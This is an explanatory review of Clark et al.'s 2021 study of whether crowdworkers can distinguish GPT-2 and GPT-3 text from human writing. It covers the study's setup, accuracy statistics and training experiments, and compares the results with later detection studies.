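# Clark et al. (2021), "All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold": can people tell GPT-3 text from human writing?

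## How the test worked: texts, evaluators and scoring

Natural language generation is the branch of computer science that builds programs to write text, such as weather reports or summaries of long documents. The method researchers trust most for evaluating these programs is to ask people to judge the output. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) examined whether these judgments are still useful when programs write fluently. They showed short texts to 780 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. Workers who judged text from GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, did somewhat better than guessing, while those who judged text from its successor, GPT-3, did no better than guessing. Clark and colleagues published the paper at the August 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational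 Linguistics, where it won an Outstanding Paper award.

### Why human ratings needed testing

The title plays on the phrase "gold standard". Researchers can also score generated text automatically, often by counting the words it shares with a human reference text. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) argue against relying on these scores, because a low score may only mean that the program chose a correct but unexpected wording, and the scores often don't match readers' judgments. They wrote that human evaluation "remains the gold standard" for judging overall quality. Their survey of 89 conference papers from 2018 shows how loosely researchers applied it. Only 55% of the papers specified how many people had taken part, and the median was four. Three papers tested whether the text did its job in actual use.

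The questions researchers asked evaluators varied just as much. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 and found 204 names for the qualities being assessed, which they reduced to 71 distinct qualities. For 311 of the 478 evaluations in those papers, they could not find the question or prompt given to evaluators.

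Clark and colleagues worried more specifically that crowdworkers, who are paid by the task and so have a reason to read fast, would mainly notice grammar and flow. Newer models rarely make mistakes there. Their errors tend to be in the content, such as a wrong fact or a sentence that contradicts the context, and readers have to follow the meaning to catch them. So the team asked people a loose and common kind of question, how human a text seems, with minimal instructions and using texts whose origin the team knew. This made the exercise a test of the evaluators, because their judgments about who wrote a text could be checked, unlike ratings of how good a story is. The format goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test a machine by whether a questioner can tell it from a person.

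### Earlier detection figures

Other groups had already run similar tests, some with more encouraging results. In *Judge the Judges*, Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues (2019) had 900 crowdworkers label 20 product reviews each, half of them real Amazon reviews and half the output of twelve text generators from before 2018. Individual answers were right 66.6% of the time. The workers recognised 79% of the human reviews but only 54% of the machine-generated ones, so much of their success came from a tendency to answer "human".

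In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues found that evaluators were 71.4% accurate on excerpts from GPT-2 Large, a smaller version of the GPT-2 model in the 2021 study. The evaluators were university students who had first gone through ten examples as a group. The researchers had earlier tried crowdworkers, whose accuracy stayed around 50% even on the longest excerpts.

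The figure for GPT-3 came from its developers, Brown, Mann and colleagues. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), they showed news articles of about 200 words to about 80 US participants per model. Accuracy at telling generated articles from human ones fell from 76% for the smallest model in the GPT-3 family to 52% for the largest. A second run with articles of about 500 words also gave 52% for the largest model. Participants could answer "I don't know", which the researchers left out of the score.

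Clark and colleagues cite all three figures but warn against comparing them directly with their own, because the setup, texts and participants differ. The warning matters most for the 71.4%, because Ippolito's crowdworkers, who did not have the ten examples, scored near chance on a model far weaker than GPT-3. A fall from 71% to 50% between two studies may therefore be due as much to differences in the readers as to differences in the generated text.

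### The two models

GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2 XL* model card. The GPT-3 model in the study, which OpenAI called davinci, has 175 billion. Both are base models, trained only to continue a text. OpenAI's page for davinci's replacement, *davinci-002*, describes the company's GPT base models as "not trained with instruction following". A chatbot of the kind most people now use has had further training, so the study did not test anything like one. No one can repeat the GPT-3 half of the study with the same model through OpenAI's service, because OpenAI scheduled the original davinci for withdrawal on January 4, 2024.

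A base model generates text by continuing a prompt. For each generated text, the team gave the model three complete human-written texts of the same kind, which they call priming texts, followed by the opening of a fourth for it to continue. All generated texts within a domain (stories, news articles or recipes) had the same three priming texts. Brown and colleagues had used this "three-shot" setup for GPT-3. It is unusual for GPT-2, but the team used it for both so that only the model would change.

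They also used GPT-3's default temperature of 0.7 for both. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a probability. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, rescales the results to sum to one, and then draws a word at random according to the new probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.7, a word that was twice as likely as another becomes about 2.7 times as likely, and rare words turn up less often.

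The temperature of 0.7 probably made detection harder. Ippolito and colleagues found that people spot machine-generated text partly by the odd phrases and lapses in sense that follow an unlikely word. When they restricted GPT-2 to the 40 most likely words at each step, their evaluators were right 64% of the time. This rose to 77% under a looser rule, which allowed the most likely words that together covered 96% of the total probability. They did not test a temperature of 0.7 on people, but it also makes unlikely words rarer.

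### The texts

Each domain had 50 human texts, 50 from GPT-2 and 50 from GPT-3, which makes 450 texts in all.

| Domain | Source of the human texts | Opening that the model had to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | WritingPrompts, a dataset of stories from the website Reddit | "Once upon a time" |
| News articles | 15 local US newspapers | Headline and first sentence of a real article |
| Recipes | RecipeNLG, a dataset of 2.2 million recipes from the web | Title and ingredient list of a real recipe |

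For the stories, Clark and colleagues found 255 Reddit posts that open with "Once upon a time" and drew 50 at random. This was the most open-ended domain, because the models could continue the phrase in any direction. It also had the roughest human writing, because the posts had not been filtered for quality, so evaluators who took mistakes as a sign of machine writing would tend to misjudge it. The team discarded and regenerated any machine story that overlapped a priming text by more than 80% (nine from GPT-2, two from GPT-3), since a near-copy of a human story would have been almost impossible to identify as machine-written.

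For the news domain, Clark et al. collected 2,111 recent articles from 15 newspapers, one from each of 15 randomly chosen states. They removed articles that were under 100 words, were not local news or mentioned the coronavirus pandemic. They used 50 of the remaining articles as the human texts and the openings of another 50 as prompts for the models. Because the stories were recent and local, the models had little chance to reproduce text from their training data. The models made more structural errors in news than in the other domains. They sometimes began a new headline before the current article had ended, or produced a malformed end-of-file tag. Evaluators who recognised these errors could use them to identify machine-generated text.

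Recipes are the most constrained domain because the text has to use the listed ingredients to make the dish in the title. As with news, the human recipes and the openings used to prompt the models came from separate sets of 50, so evaluators could not compare human and machine versions of the same article or recipe.

The team used only texts of at least 100 words and cut each one at the end of the sentence that reached that length. Short excerpts generally make the task harder, since Ippolito's evaluators became more accurate as they saw more of a passage. It is less clear whether longer excerpts would have helped with GPT-3. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 repeats itself, contradicts itself and loses coherence over long passages, and these faults are less likely to appear within 100 words. But their participants did no better with 500 words of news than with 200.

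### What an evaluator saw

Each evaluator received five excerpts from one domain, and the machine-generated ones all came from the same model. A few sentences of instructions explained that either a person or a computer algorithm had written each text, that an excerpt might stop abruptly, and that every excerpt began with human-written words in bold, which the evaluator should ignore. The instructions didn't describe what machine-generated text looks like or give the number of machine-generated excerpts to expect. But unlike someone who comes across an article online, the evaluators knew that some of the texts might be machine-generated.

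Evaluators rated each text on a four-point scale shown below it: definitely human-written, possibly human-written, possibly machine-written or definitely machine-written. The team took the scale from Ippolito and colleagues.

Evaluators who chose "definitely human-written" then had to answer "Why did you select this rating?" Those who chose any other rating, even "possibly human-written", had to answer "What would you change to make it seem more human-like?" Most explanations of a "machine" verdict are therefore suggested changes, and a reader has to infer from them what made the evaluator suspicious.

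### The evaluators

All the evaluators came through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks and a common source of participants in this field. They had to be in the United States, to have completed more than 1,000 tasks, and to have had over 95% of their work accepted. The three domains and two models made six settings, and the team recruited 130 people for each. They chose that number with a power analysis, which calculates how many participants an experiment needs to have a good chance of detecting a real effect. No one took part in more than one setting. Each of the 780 evaluators judged five texts, for a total of 3,900 judgments, or six to seven per text in each setting.

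Evaluators earned $1.25 for the task, which the team based on a rate of about $10 an hour. That allowed seven and a half minutes for all five texts, or 90 seconds to read, rate and explain each one. This is enough time for close reading, but evaluators had no financial incentive to do it because the fee did not depend on being right. Tiredness is less likely to have hurt their accuracy. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that accuracy in a similar task declined only after about 30 texts in a row. Five texts may instead have been too few for evaluators to get a feel for the material.

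The team rejected the work of 445 people, 18.6% of all participants in this test and the follow-up with trained evaluators. They rejected work if an explanation copied the text, contradicted the rating, ignored the instructions, or was too short or vague to interpret. They did not consider accuracy. The filter will still have removed some careless evaluators, so if it affected the accuracy results, it probably raised them.

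### From ratings to scores

For most of the analysis, Clark and colleagues merged the four ratings into two, counting "definitely" and "possibly" human-written as "human" and the two machine ratings as "machine". They kept the share of "definitely" answers as a separate measure of confidence.

An invented example shows how the scores work. Two evaluators read the same ten texts, five human and five machine-generated, and give 20 answers between them:

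| | Answered "machine" | Answered "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated texts (10 answers) | 4 | 6 |
| Human texts (10 answers) | 3 | 7 |

**Accuracy** is the share of all answers that are right, here (4 + 7) / 20, or 55%. Since half the texts come from each source, guessing gives 50%, the chance level.

**Recall** is the share of machine-generated texts that evaluators called machine-generated, here 4 of 10, or 40%. **Precision** is the share of "machine" answers that were correct, here 4 of 7, or 57%. The study also reports F1, which combines the two as twice their product divided by their sum, here 47%.

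The **false-alarm rate** is the share of human texts that evaluators wrongly called machine-generated, here 3 of 10, or 30%. The paper does not list it, but when the two kinds of text are equally common it follows from the other figures:

accuracy = 50% + (recall − false-alarm rate) / 2

In the example, accuracy is 50% + (40% − 30%) / 2 = 55%. Recall means little by itself, because detection is measured by the gap between recall and the false-alarm rate. An evaluator who answers "machine" every time has a recall of 100%, but also a false-alarm rate of 100% and therefore an accuracy of 50%.

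**Response bias** is a tendency to favour one answer regardless of the text. The two invented evaluators said "human" 13 times out of 20, although only half the texts were human. A bias towards "human" lowers both recall and the false-alarm rate. It can also make people seem good at recognising human writing when they are mostly just inclined to say "human", as in the product-review study.

**Krippendorff's alpha** measures how much evaluators agree with one another, whether or not their answers are correct. It equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same answers were assigned to the texts at random. With 7 "machine" and 13 "human" answers, *D*ₑ is 0.48. If the two evaluators disagreed on three of the ten texts, *D*ₒ is 0.3 and alpha is 0.37. If they disagreed on five, alpha is −0.04, which is about what chance would produce.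 Both cases are consistent with the table above and its accuracy of 55%. Among 2018 papers that reported agreement, van der Lee and colleagues mostly found values between 0.3 and 0.5, though the papers used several different measures.

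## Untrained evaluators: their accuracy and their reasons

Untrained evaluators, who received only the basic instructions, were right 57.9% of the time when the machine-generated texts came from GPT-2 and 49.9% when they came from GPT-3. The table gives Clark and colleagues' results by domain, with an asterisk where accuracy was significantly above chance. The false-alarm rates are calculated from accuracy and recall, so they may be off by a few points because of rounding.

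| Model | Domain | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate | "Human" answers | "Definitely" answers | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Stories | 62%* | 56% | 32% | 55% | 52% | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 | News | 57%* | 47% | 33% | 60% | 51% | 0.09 |
| GPT-2 | Recipes | 55% | 40% | 30% | 65% | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-3 | Stories | 48% | 36% | 40% | 62% | 48% | 0.03 |
| GPT-3 | News | 51% | 37% | 35% | 66% | 52% | 0.05 |
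| GPT-3 | Recipes | 50% | 34% | 34% | 66% | 51% | 0.00 |

Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% with GPT-2 to 48% with GPT-3. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, was 0.57 for this drop, conventionally a medium effect. Recall fell by 20 points. The false-alarm rate also rose, from about 32% to 40%, although the same 50 human stories were used in both conditions. Perhaps GPT-2's clumsier stories made the human ones easier to recognise by contrast.

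When judging stories by humans and GPT-3, evaluators called the human ones machine-generated slightly more often. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and Clark and colleagues found no evidence that accuracy on GPT-3 text varied by domain (F = 0.78, p = 0.46).

### What "at chance" means

The team used a t-test to compare evaluators' average accuracy for each model with 50%. The statistic *t* is the average minus 50%, divided by the standard error, which is how much such an average typically differs from the true value because of random sampling. For GPT-2, *t* was 6.58 (p < 0.0001), far larger than chance would be likely to produce. For GPT-3, it was −0.09 (p = 0.93), so a group of people who were guessing would land at least this far from 50% about 93% of the time.

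The 49.9% accuracy is compatible with guessing, but it doesn't show that true accuracy was exactly 50%. Each model had 390 evaluators who read five texts each, which makes 1,950 judgments. If every judgment were independent, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,950), or 1.13 percentage points. A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors around 49.9%, from about 47.7% to 52.1%. True accuracy could therefore plausibly be 51% or 52%, though 55% is very unlikely. The interval includes the 52% that Brown and colleagues measured for GPT-3's news articles.

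The judgments weren't independent, because each person made five and several people judged each text. The grouping by person probably matters little. The GPT-2 result implies a standard error of 7.9 / 6.58, or 1.2 points, and the test's 388 degrees of freedom suggest that the team used one score per person. The grouping by text is a bigger problem. Each domain had only 50 GPT-3 texts, all generated with the same three priming texts, and another batch might have been easier or harder to spot. An interval for GPT-3's writing in general should be wider than 47.7% to 52.1%.

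The missing asterisk for GPT-2's recipes does not mean that people could not detect them. Because Clark and colleagues ran many tests, they required a p-value below 0.00333, which is the usual 0.05 divided by 15. With 650 judgments, an accuracy of 55% is about 2.5 standard errors above chance, for a p-value of roughly 0.01. This would have passed the usual threshold.

A few evaluators could also be skilled even though the average is 50%, but five texts per person are too few to identify them. If 390 people guessed at random, about 12 would get all five right.

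### Confident answers, mostly "human"

In the GPT-3 condition, about 65% of answers were "human", although only half the texts were. This response bias partly explains the low recall of 34% to 37%. It doesn't explain why accuracy was at chance, because evaluators of GPT-2's recipes answered "human" just as often and still had a recall about 10 points above their false-alarm rate, a gap that disappeared with GPT-3.

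Evaluators were about as confident with GPT-3 as with GPT-2. They chose "definitely" for about half of their answers with each model, even though they were right eight percentage points less often with GPT-3.

The evaluators also hardly agreed with one another. If 65% of answers are "human", two evaluators will give the same answer to about 55% of texts by chance (0.65² + 0.35²), and alpha values between 0 and 0.05 mean that they agreed barely more often than that. Different people suspected different texts of being machine-written. If the same texts had fooled nearly everyone, accuracy could still have been 50%, but agreement would have been high.

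### How the team sorted the reasons

To find out what evaluators were looking at, Clark and colleagues analysed 150 of the comments that people in the GPT-3 condition had written to explain their ratings. They picked 50 evaluators at random from each domain and took one comment from each. Two of the authors labelled every comment, using a list of labels that the team had drawn up and refined on comments from an earlier pilot study. A comment could have several labels, which fell into three groups:

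- **Form** (47.1% of labels) is about how the text is written, including its grammar, level of detail and style.
- **Content** (24.6%) is about what the text says, for instance whether it is accurate, consistent and sensible. One evaluator objected to a recipe that called for baking on top of the stove.
- **Machine capabilities** (28.3%) covers remarks on what a machine could or could not write, and guesses about the writer's intentions.

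Evaluators mentioned spelling, grammar or punctuation in 45 of the 150 comments, and style or tone in 24. Clark and colleagues considered these poor clues because GPT-3 writes fluently and adapts easily to different kinds of text.

The wording of the task may have inflated the share of comments about form. Unless they rated a text "definitely human-written", evaluators were asked what they would change, which invites corrections to grammar and phrasing. An evaluator who mainly objected that a story's plot didn't develop might still have suggested a change to its punctuation.

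Sorting comments also involves judgment, and the paper does not report how often the two annotators agreed. In a similar exercise, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, used five categories to sort the reasons people gave for telling a person from a chatbot. The two researchers at first disagreed on 39% of the cases.

### The same feature, opposite verdicts

The paper opens with a GPT-3 story about a pirate who would rather chase sharks away from his ship than sail abroad for booty, and who wishes he were at home with his wife and son. One evaluator was sure a person had written it, because the longing for home was a "personal description a machine wouldn't understand". Others decided a machine had written it, sometimes because of the same features that had convinced people it was human.

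Clark and colleagues found throughout the sample that evaluators used formality, spelling and grammar mistakes, and clarity to justify both "human" and "machine" verdicts. Opposite observations could also lead evaluators to judge a text human. One wrote, "The writer used proper grammar and punctuation. No bot could write this". Another wrote, "Lack of oxford comma. A computer would know better."

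Many of the comments underestimated what language models could do in 2021. Some evaluators thought a machine could not be casual, whimsical or emotional, and one doubted that AI could write recipes at all. Another reasoned that an article with quotations in it had to be human, since AI can't interview people, but a language model can make quotations up. A few evaluators overestimated the models, including one who had no idea whether people wrote anything these days. The paper says most evaluators' beliefs underestimated or misunderstood the models, but it doesn't give a count. The 28.3% is a share of labels and includes any speculation about the writer, right or wrong, so it can't serve as that count.

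### The pilot study

Before the main experiment, the team tried the task on 22 crowdworkers and 11 graduate students in natural language processing, who read stories by people, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The most accurate evaluators looked for features such as repetition and were less likely to mention style. Crowdworkers mentioned grammar and spelling far more often than the students, who more often mentioned repetition, factual accuracy and common sense.

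A reader looking for repetition might have noticed it in the pirate story, where the word "pirate" appears six times in the first four sentences and two of those sentences are about what he "would rather" do. But repetition is common in fairy tales, so the clue isn't conclusive even here. The pilot was small, and it included GPT-2, whose stories people could detect anyway. The pilot suggests which clues are worth testing, but the students may have done other things differently too.

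### Did wrong beliefs cause the low accuracy?

Clark and colleagues suspect that accuracy was low partly because evaluators assumed machines can't write about human feelings and intentions. The evaluators' comments make this plausible, but the inference from them has several gaps.

A general belief that machines write badly would make people answer "human" more often for every text. That would explain the response bias but leave much of the gap between recall and the false-alarm rate intact. The bias could also come from a tendency to assume that others are honest, which Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, note from studies of lying. They saw a similar lean towards "human" in their own experiments. For accuracy to fall to chance, evaluators must have lacked useful clues, or followed misleading ones often enough to cancel out the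 useful ones.

The reasons people give are some evidence of how they decided, but not a reliable record, because an evaluator can form an impression first and look for a reason only when asked for one. Jakesch and colleagues warn that such self-reports can be misleading, and name the 2021 study as one that drew its conclusions from them. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed each of 3,824 people two answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and asked which was which and why. They then compared the features people mentioned with the features that statistically predicted their choices. The two matched fairly well with GPT-4, but with GPT-5, when the task was to pick out the AI's answer, they overlapped no more than chance would produce.

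Even an honestly reported reason may not have led to a wrong answer, and Clark and colleagues' coding doesn't connect reasons with correctness. Later studies did, including Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues' *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), in which students played a game where a passage appeared one sentence at a time and usually switched from human to machine-generated text at some point. Players earned five points for stopping at the first machine-generated sentence, one point less for each sentence they were late, and nothing if they stopped too early. They averaged 1.78 points when they gave grammar as their reason, and 2.53 to 2.57 when they pointed to a lack of common sense, irrelevance or a contradiction. Random guessing would have earned 1.31. This supports Clark and colleagues' low opinion of grammar as a clue, although most of the text came from GPT-2, and players who noticed contradictions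 may simply have been reading more carefully.

Research on chatbots supports this. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), questioners most often based their verdicts on linguistic style, but they were more accurate when they cited how a partner handled questions or what the partner didn't know. The clearest case of a belief that misled judges comes from Segersven and Henttonen's Finnish-language test. Judges took colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 judgments, of which 2 were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. However, the chatbot had been instructed to use everyday expressions, whereas GPT-3 in 2021 had no such instructions and was only continuing a text.

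Jakesch and colleagues come closest to testing the explanation on models of the same period. They collected profiles from dating, freelancing and holiday-rental websites and generated others with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models they had fine-tuned on such profiles. Participants identified the source correctly about 52% of the time. The researchers checked which features of a profile were associated with an "AI" verdict and which with actual AI authorship, rather than relying on the reasons people gave. Nonsense and repetition were associated with both. Profiles with grammatical problems had 5% higher odds of being judged AI-written, but 15% lower odds of actually being AI-written. Participants were therefore using some useful clues, but also misleading ones that cancelled part of the benefit.

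The researchers also estimated how well the useful clues could identify AI-generated profiles. They had two or three other crowdworkers rate each profile, and classified it as AI-generated if at least one called it nonsensical or repetitive. This rule was right 58.8% of the time. It combines several people's judgments, so one person using the same clues would probably do worse. If GPT-3's stories, news and recipes were similar to the profiles, wrong beliefs may have lowered the accuracy of Clark and colleagues' evaluators by several percentage points, but with those beliefs corrected, they would still have misjudged about two texts in five.

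## Three short trainings and what they changed

If evaluators did badly partly because they looked for the wrong things, telling or showing them what to look for should help. Clark and colleagues tested this in a second study by giving workers one of three short trainings, meant to keep the task quick and cheap, before they judged five texts each. The human and GPT-3 texts, the rating scale and the rules for rejecting careless work were the same as before. The study used 130 new workers for each training in each domain, for a total of 1,170 people and 5,850 judgments.

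### What the evaluators went through

The Instructions training added a short list of advice to the basic instructions. It advised evaluators to watch for factual errors, contradictions and repetition, since machines often repeat words or give redundant information. It also warned that grammar, spelling and style can mislead, because people make mistakes too and AI systems imitate style well enough that a text which "looks right" may still be machine-generated. The team based the advice on Ippolito and colleagues' work and its own pilot study. The fee stayed at $1.25 because evaluators had no extra task, and they could easily skip the advice.

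The Examples training had three practice rounds. In each, the evaluator rated a text and then saw the right answer with a short explanation. One machine-generated practice story was about a man "in a place that was not a place at all", who sits and thinks but can't speak or move. In the explanation, evaluators read that the story was repetitive and didn't seem to go anywhere. Each domain had its own practice texts and explanations, and the fee rose to $1.75 to cover the extra reading.

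In the Comparison training, evaluators saw each of those practice texts next to one that had the same opening but came from the other source, and had to pick the machine-generated one. For example, the story of the man in no place appeared beside a person's joking version of Little Red Riding Hood. The explanations were the same as in the Examples training. Evaluators earned $2.25 because they had six practice texts to read.

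The team also tried a fourth training, which asked evaluators to rewrite machine-generated text to make it more humanlike. Fewer than 30% of workers stayed with the task, and the team rejected over half of the work, so they dropped this training.

### The effect on accuracy

The asterisk marks the only overall accuracy that was significantly higher than without training.

| Training | Stories | News | Recipes | Overall |
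|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 50% | 56% | 50% | 52% |
| Examples | 57% | 53% | 56% | 55%* |
| Comparison | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% |

The Examples training raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points for stories, 1.9 for news and 6.2 for recipes. The overall gain was statistically significant (p < 0.003, after adjusting for comparisons among several groups) but small by the usual convention (Cohen's d = 0.25). The gain was not significant in any single domain, and Clark and colleagues concluded that none of the trainings reliably improved detection across domains.

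One of the trainings worked a little, so that conclusion does not mean that training did nothing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, introduces the result with the words "Training does not close the gap". This is fair if the gap is the distance to reliable detection, and the same sentence gives the figure of 55%. Jakesch and colleagues cite the 2021 study for the broader view that the potential for improving people's intuition is "likely limited", but the study tested only trainings that take a few minutes.

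Training may have helped in individual domains even though none showed a significant gain. Each domain had only a third of the evaluators, so its averages are less precise. Scores based on five texts have a standard deviation of roughly 22 points across evaluators. With 130 people in each group, the difference between trained and untrained evaluators has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The gain for stories is about three standard errors, which would easily pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and is close to the stricter 0.00333 that the team used. The gain for recipes is about two standard errors. The gain for news is less than one, but its 95% interval runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of nearly 8, so evaluators may have improved as much on news as on recipes.

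The same imprecision makes it hard to rank the trainings. Overall accuracy was about 2 points higher after the Examples training than after the Comparison training, with a standard error of 1.6 for the difference, so the two may have worked equally well. The best result for news, 56% after the Instructions training, may also be due to chance.

Clark and colleagues suggest that evaluators improved most on stories because the examples overcame the belief that machines can't write creatively. However, evaluators improved nearly as much on recipes, where creativity hardly matters, and the differences between domains could be due to chance.

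### Better detection or more suspicion?

After the Examples and Comparison trainings, evaluators said "machine" more often. That alone raises recall, so the false-alarm rate matters too. When half the texts are machine-generated, the share of "machine" answers is the average of recall and the false-alarm rate, so:

false-alarm rate = 2 × share of "machine" answers − recall

Untrained evaluators labeled stories "human" 62.2% of the time and "machine" 37.8% of the time. Recall was 36%, so the false-alarm rate was 2 × 37.8% − 36%, or about 40%. The false-alarm rates in the other rows come from the same calculation.

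| Training (stories) | "Human" answers | "Machine" answers | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 37.8% | 36% | 40% |
| Examples | 53.7% | 46.3% | 53% | 40% |
| Comparison | 48.5% | 51.5% | 57% | 46% |

With the Examples training, recall rose by 17 points and the false-alarm rate didn't change. Evaluators identified more of the machine-generated stories without mislabeling more of the human ones. If they had just become more suspicious of every story, both rates would have risen by about 8 points and accuracy would have stayed at 48%.

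The Comparison training produced the highest recall, but some of the increase came from evaluators labeling more texts machine-generated regardless of who wrote them, since the false-alarm rate also rose by 6 points. For recipes, this explains nearly all of the increase, since recall rose from 34% to 46% while accuracy rose only from 50% to 51%. Perhaps seeing three pairs, each with one machine-generated text, led evaluators to expect that half of the texts in the main task would be machine-generated too.

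Clark and colleagues point out that these two trainings gave the highest F1 scores as well as the highest recall. F1 is an unreliable measure of improvement here, because it can also rise when people answer "machine" more often. Someone who always answered "machine" would have an F1 of 67%, higher than any group in the study.

### Reasons, confidence and agreement

The team labelled another 150 comments, this time from evaluators who had gone through the Examples training, with the same scheme as before.

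| Share of labels | No training | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Form | 47.1% | 32.5% |
| Content | 24.6% | 50.0% |
| Machine capabilities | 28.3% | 17.5% |

Comments about content doubled after training, and evaluators speculated less about what machines can do, although the training didn't specifically address such beliefs. This is only weak evidence that wrong beliefs had lowered accuracy, because evaluators had just seen good reasons in the training's explanations, and some may have repeated that kind of reason without reading any differently. As before, the coding didn't link reasons to correct answers.

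The trainings changed the reasons people gave much more than they changed accuracy. One explanation is that 100 words of GPT-3 text contained few clues, even for a careful reader, that a machine wrote it. Jakesch and colleagues' rule for detecting AI-generated profiles, based on nonsense and repetition, also had only modest success.

The Examples training made evaluators somewhat more accurate and considerably more confident. They chose "definitely" for 64% to 66% of their answers, compared with about 50% without training. The Comparison training raised that share by a few points, and the Instructions training left it roughly unchanged.

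Agreement between evaluators stayed low. Alpha was highest, at 0.11, after the Instructions training on stories, where accuracy was only 50%. The advice may therefore have led people to suspect the same stories without helping them judge correctly. Low agreement is expected even where training helped, because alpha would be only about 0.02 if evaluators of stories shared nothing except the modest ability they had after the Examples training.

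### What Clark and colleagues recommend

Clark and colleagues recommend that researchers who have to use small batches of crowdworkers train them with examples, which show people how good machine-generated text can be and how carefully they need to read. They also advise asking evaluators for their reasons, since evaluators may not be using the criteria the researcher has in mind. They recommend that published papers describe the instructions and training evaluators received. They suggest that longer projects with qualified, extensively trained evaluators may work better on the same platforms.

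More broadly, they recommend judging a text less by how good or humanlike it seems in isolation and more by whether it is useful. In TuringAdvice, one of their examples, people rate how helpful language models' advice is. In two others, Choose Your Own Adventure and Storium, people write stories with a model's help, which gives them a reason to read its suggestions closely. The team also recommends the guessing game that Dugan and colleagues later used in their study.

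The case for judging generated text by its usefulness doesn't depend on the training results. A program that writes recipes should produce ones that people can cook from, whether or not they can tell who wrote them. The results support training evaluators with examples, but only indirectly. Examples made people slightly better at identifying the source of a text, but most evaluations measure quality, and the team didn't test whether trained evaluators judge quality any better.

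### Feedback after every answer

A later experiment produced a larger gain by a different method. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 native Czech speakers pairs of texts of about 100 words each and asked which one a person had written. The human texts came from a collection that includes fiction, blogs and transcribed speech. For each pair, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o continue the first 500 words of a text, then paired an extract from its continuation with one from the rest of the original. Each participant judged 17 scored pairs and three attention-check pairs.

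The researchers randomly chose some participants to be told after each pair which text was which, without any explanation or advice about what to look for. These participants were right 65.1% of the time (95% interval 62.4% to 67.8%), compared with 55.4% (52.0% to 58.7%) for those who saw their results only at the end. With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial, so someone who started at 55% accuracy would reach about 67% ten trials later. Without feedback, accuracy showed no clear trend.

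Feedback also reduced participants' tendency to assume that the more readable text was the human one. They found the AI-generated text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, so this assumption was usually wrong. Average confidence was about the same with and without feedback, but participants who received feedback did best when they were most certain, while those without it were right less than half the time when they were most certain.

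Because the researchers assigned participants at random, feedback is the likely cause of the difference between their two groups. It is harder to say why the gain was larger than in the 2021 study, because nearly everything else differed:

- Participants compared two texts, while Clark and colleagues' evaluators judged one at a time.
- They could learn throughout the session and not just from three practice rounds.
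- Most were young and university-educated, and many came from a laboratory's pool of volunteers and students.
- GPT-4o is a chat model, and the researchers told it to match the style of the original. They also set its temperature to 0, so it nearly always chose the most likely next word, which may have given its writing a more regular style.
- The texts were in Czech, a language with far less training data than English.

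Using pairs can explain part of the gap. In a standard model of such judgments, each text gives the reader an impression of how machine-like it is. These impressions follow a bell curve, and their average is *d*′ standard deviations higher for machine-generated texts than for human ones. A reader with no response bias who judges single texts is right with probability Φ(*d*′/2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. A reader who picks the more machine-like text of a pair is right with probability Φ(*d*′/√2), which is higher. An accuracy of 65.1% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single texts (*d*′ = 0.55), and 55.4% corresponds to about 54%. After this conversion, the gain from feedback falls from nearly 10 points to about 7, not much more than the 5.6 points that evaluators gained on average from Clark and colleagues' examples. The conversion is rough, and the 65.1%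 includes the early trials, before participants had learned much.

Practice probably matters too. Loth and colleagues saw accuracy improve over the first 15 to 20 texts in their study of news, but most participants judged far fewer, so the pattern depends on the few who kept going. Chris Callison-Burch, who led the guessing-game study, also concluded that "people can train themselves to recognize machine-generated texts". Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* that people with much longer exposure detect AI-generated articles well without special training.

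But feedback doesn't always help. Of the 1,000 people who judged freelancers' profiles for Jakesch and colleagues, half learned after each of 12 profiles whether they had been right. Their accuracy was still only 51.2%, no better than that of people without feedback. They judged single texts in English, and the model was a fine-tuned GPT-3, so their task was closer to the one in the 2021 study than the Czech task was.

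Adding advice to feedback may not be enough either. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to judge whether Reddit posts were human-written or machine-generated. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had rewritten half of them. Volunteers saw "Look for..." hints that language models had written for each post, and they learned the right answer after each judgment. They were right 51.3% of the time. The hints often drew attention to informal, human-sounding language even when the post was machine-generated.

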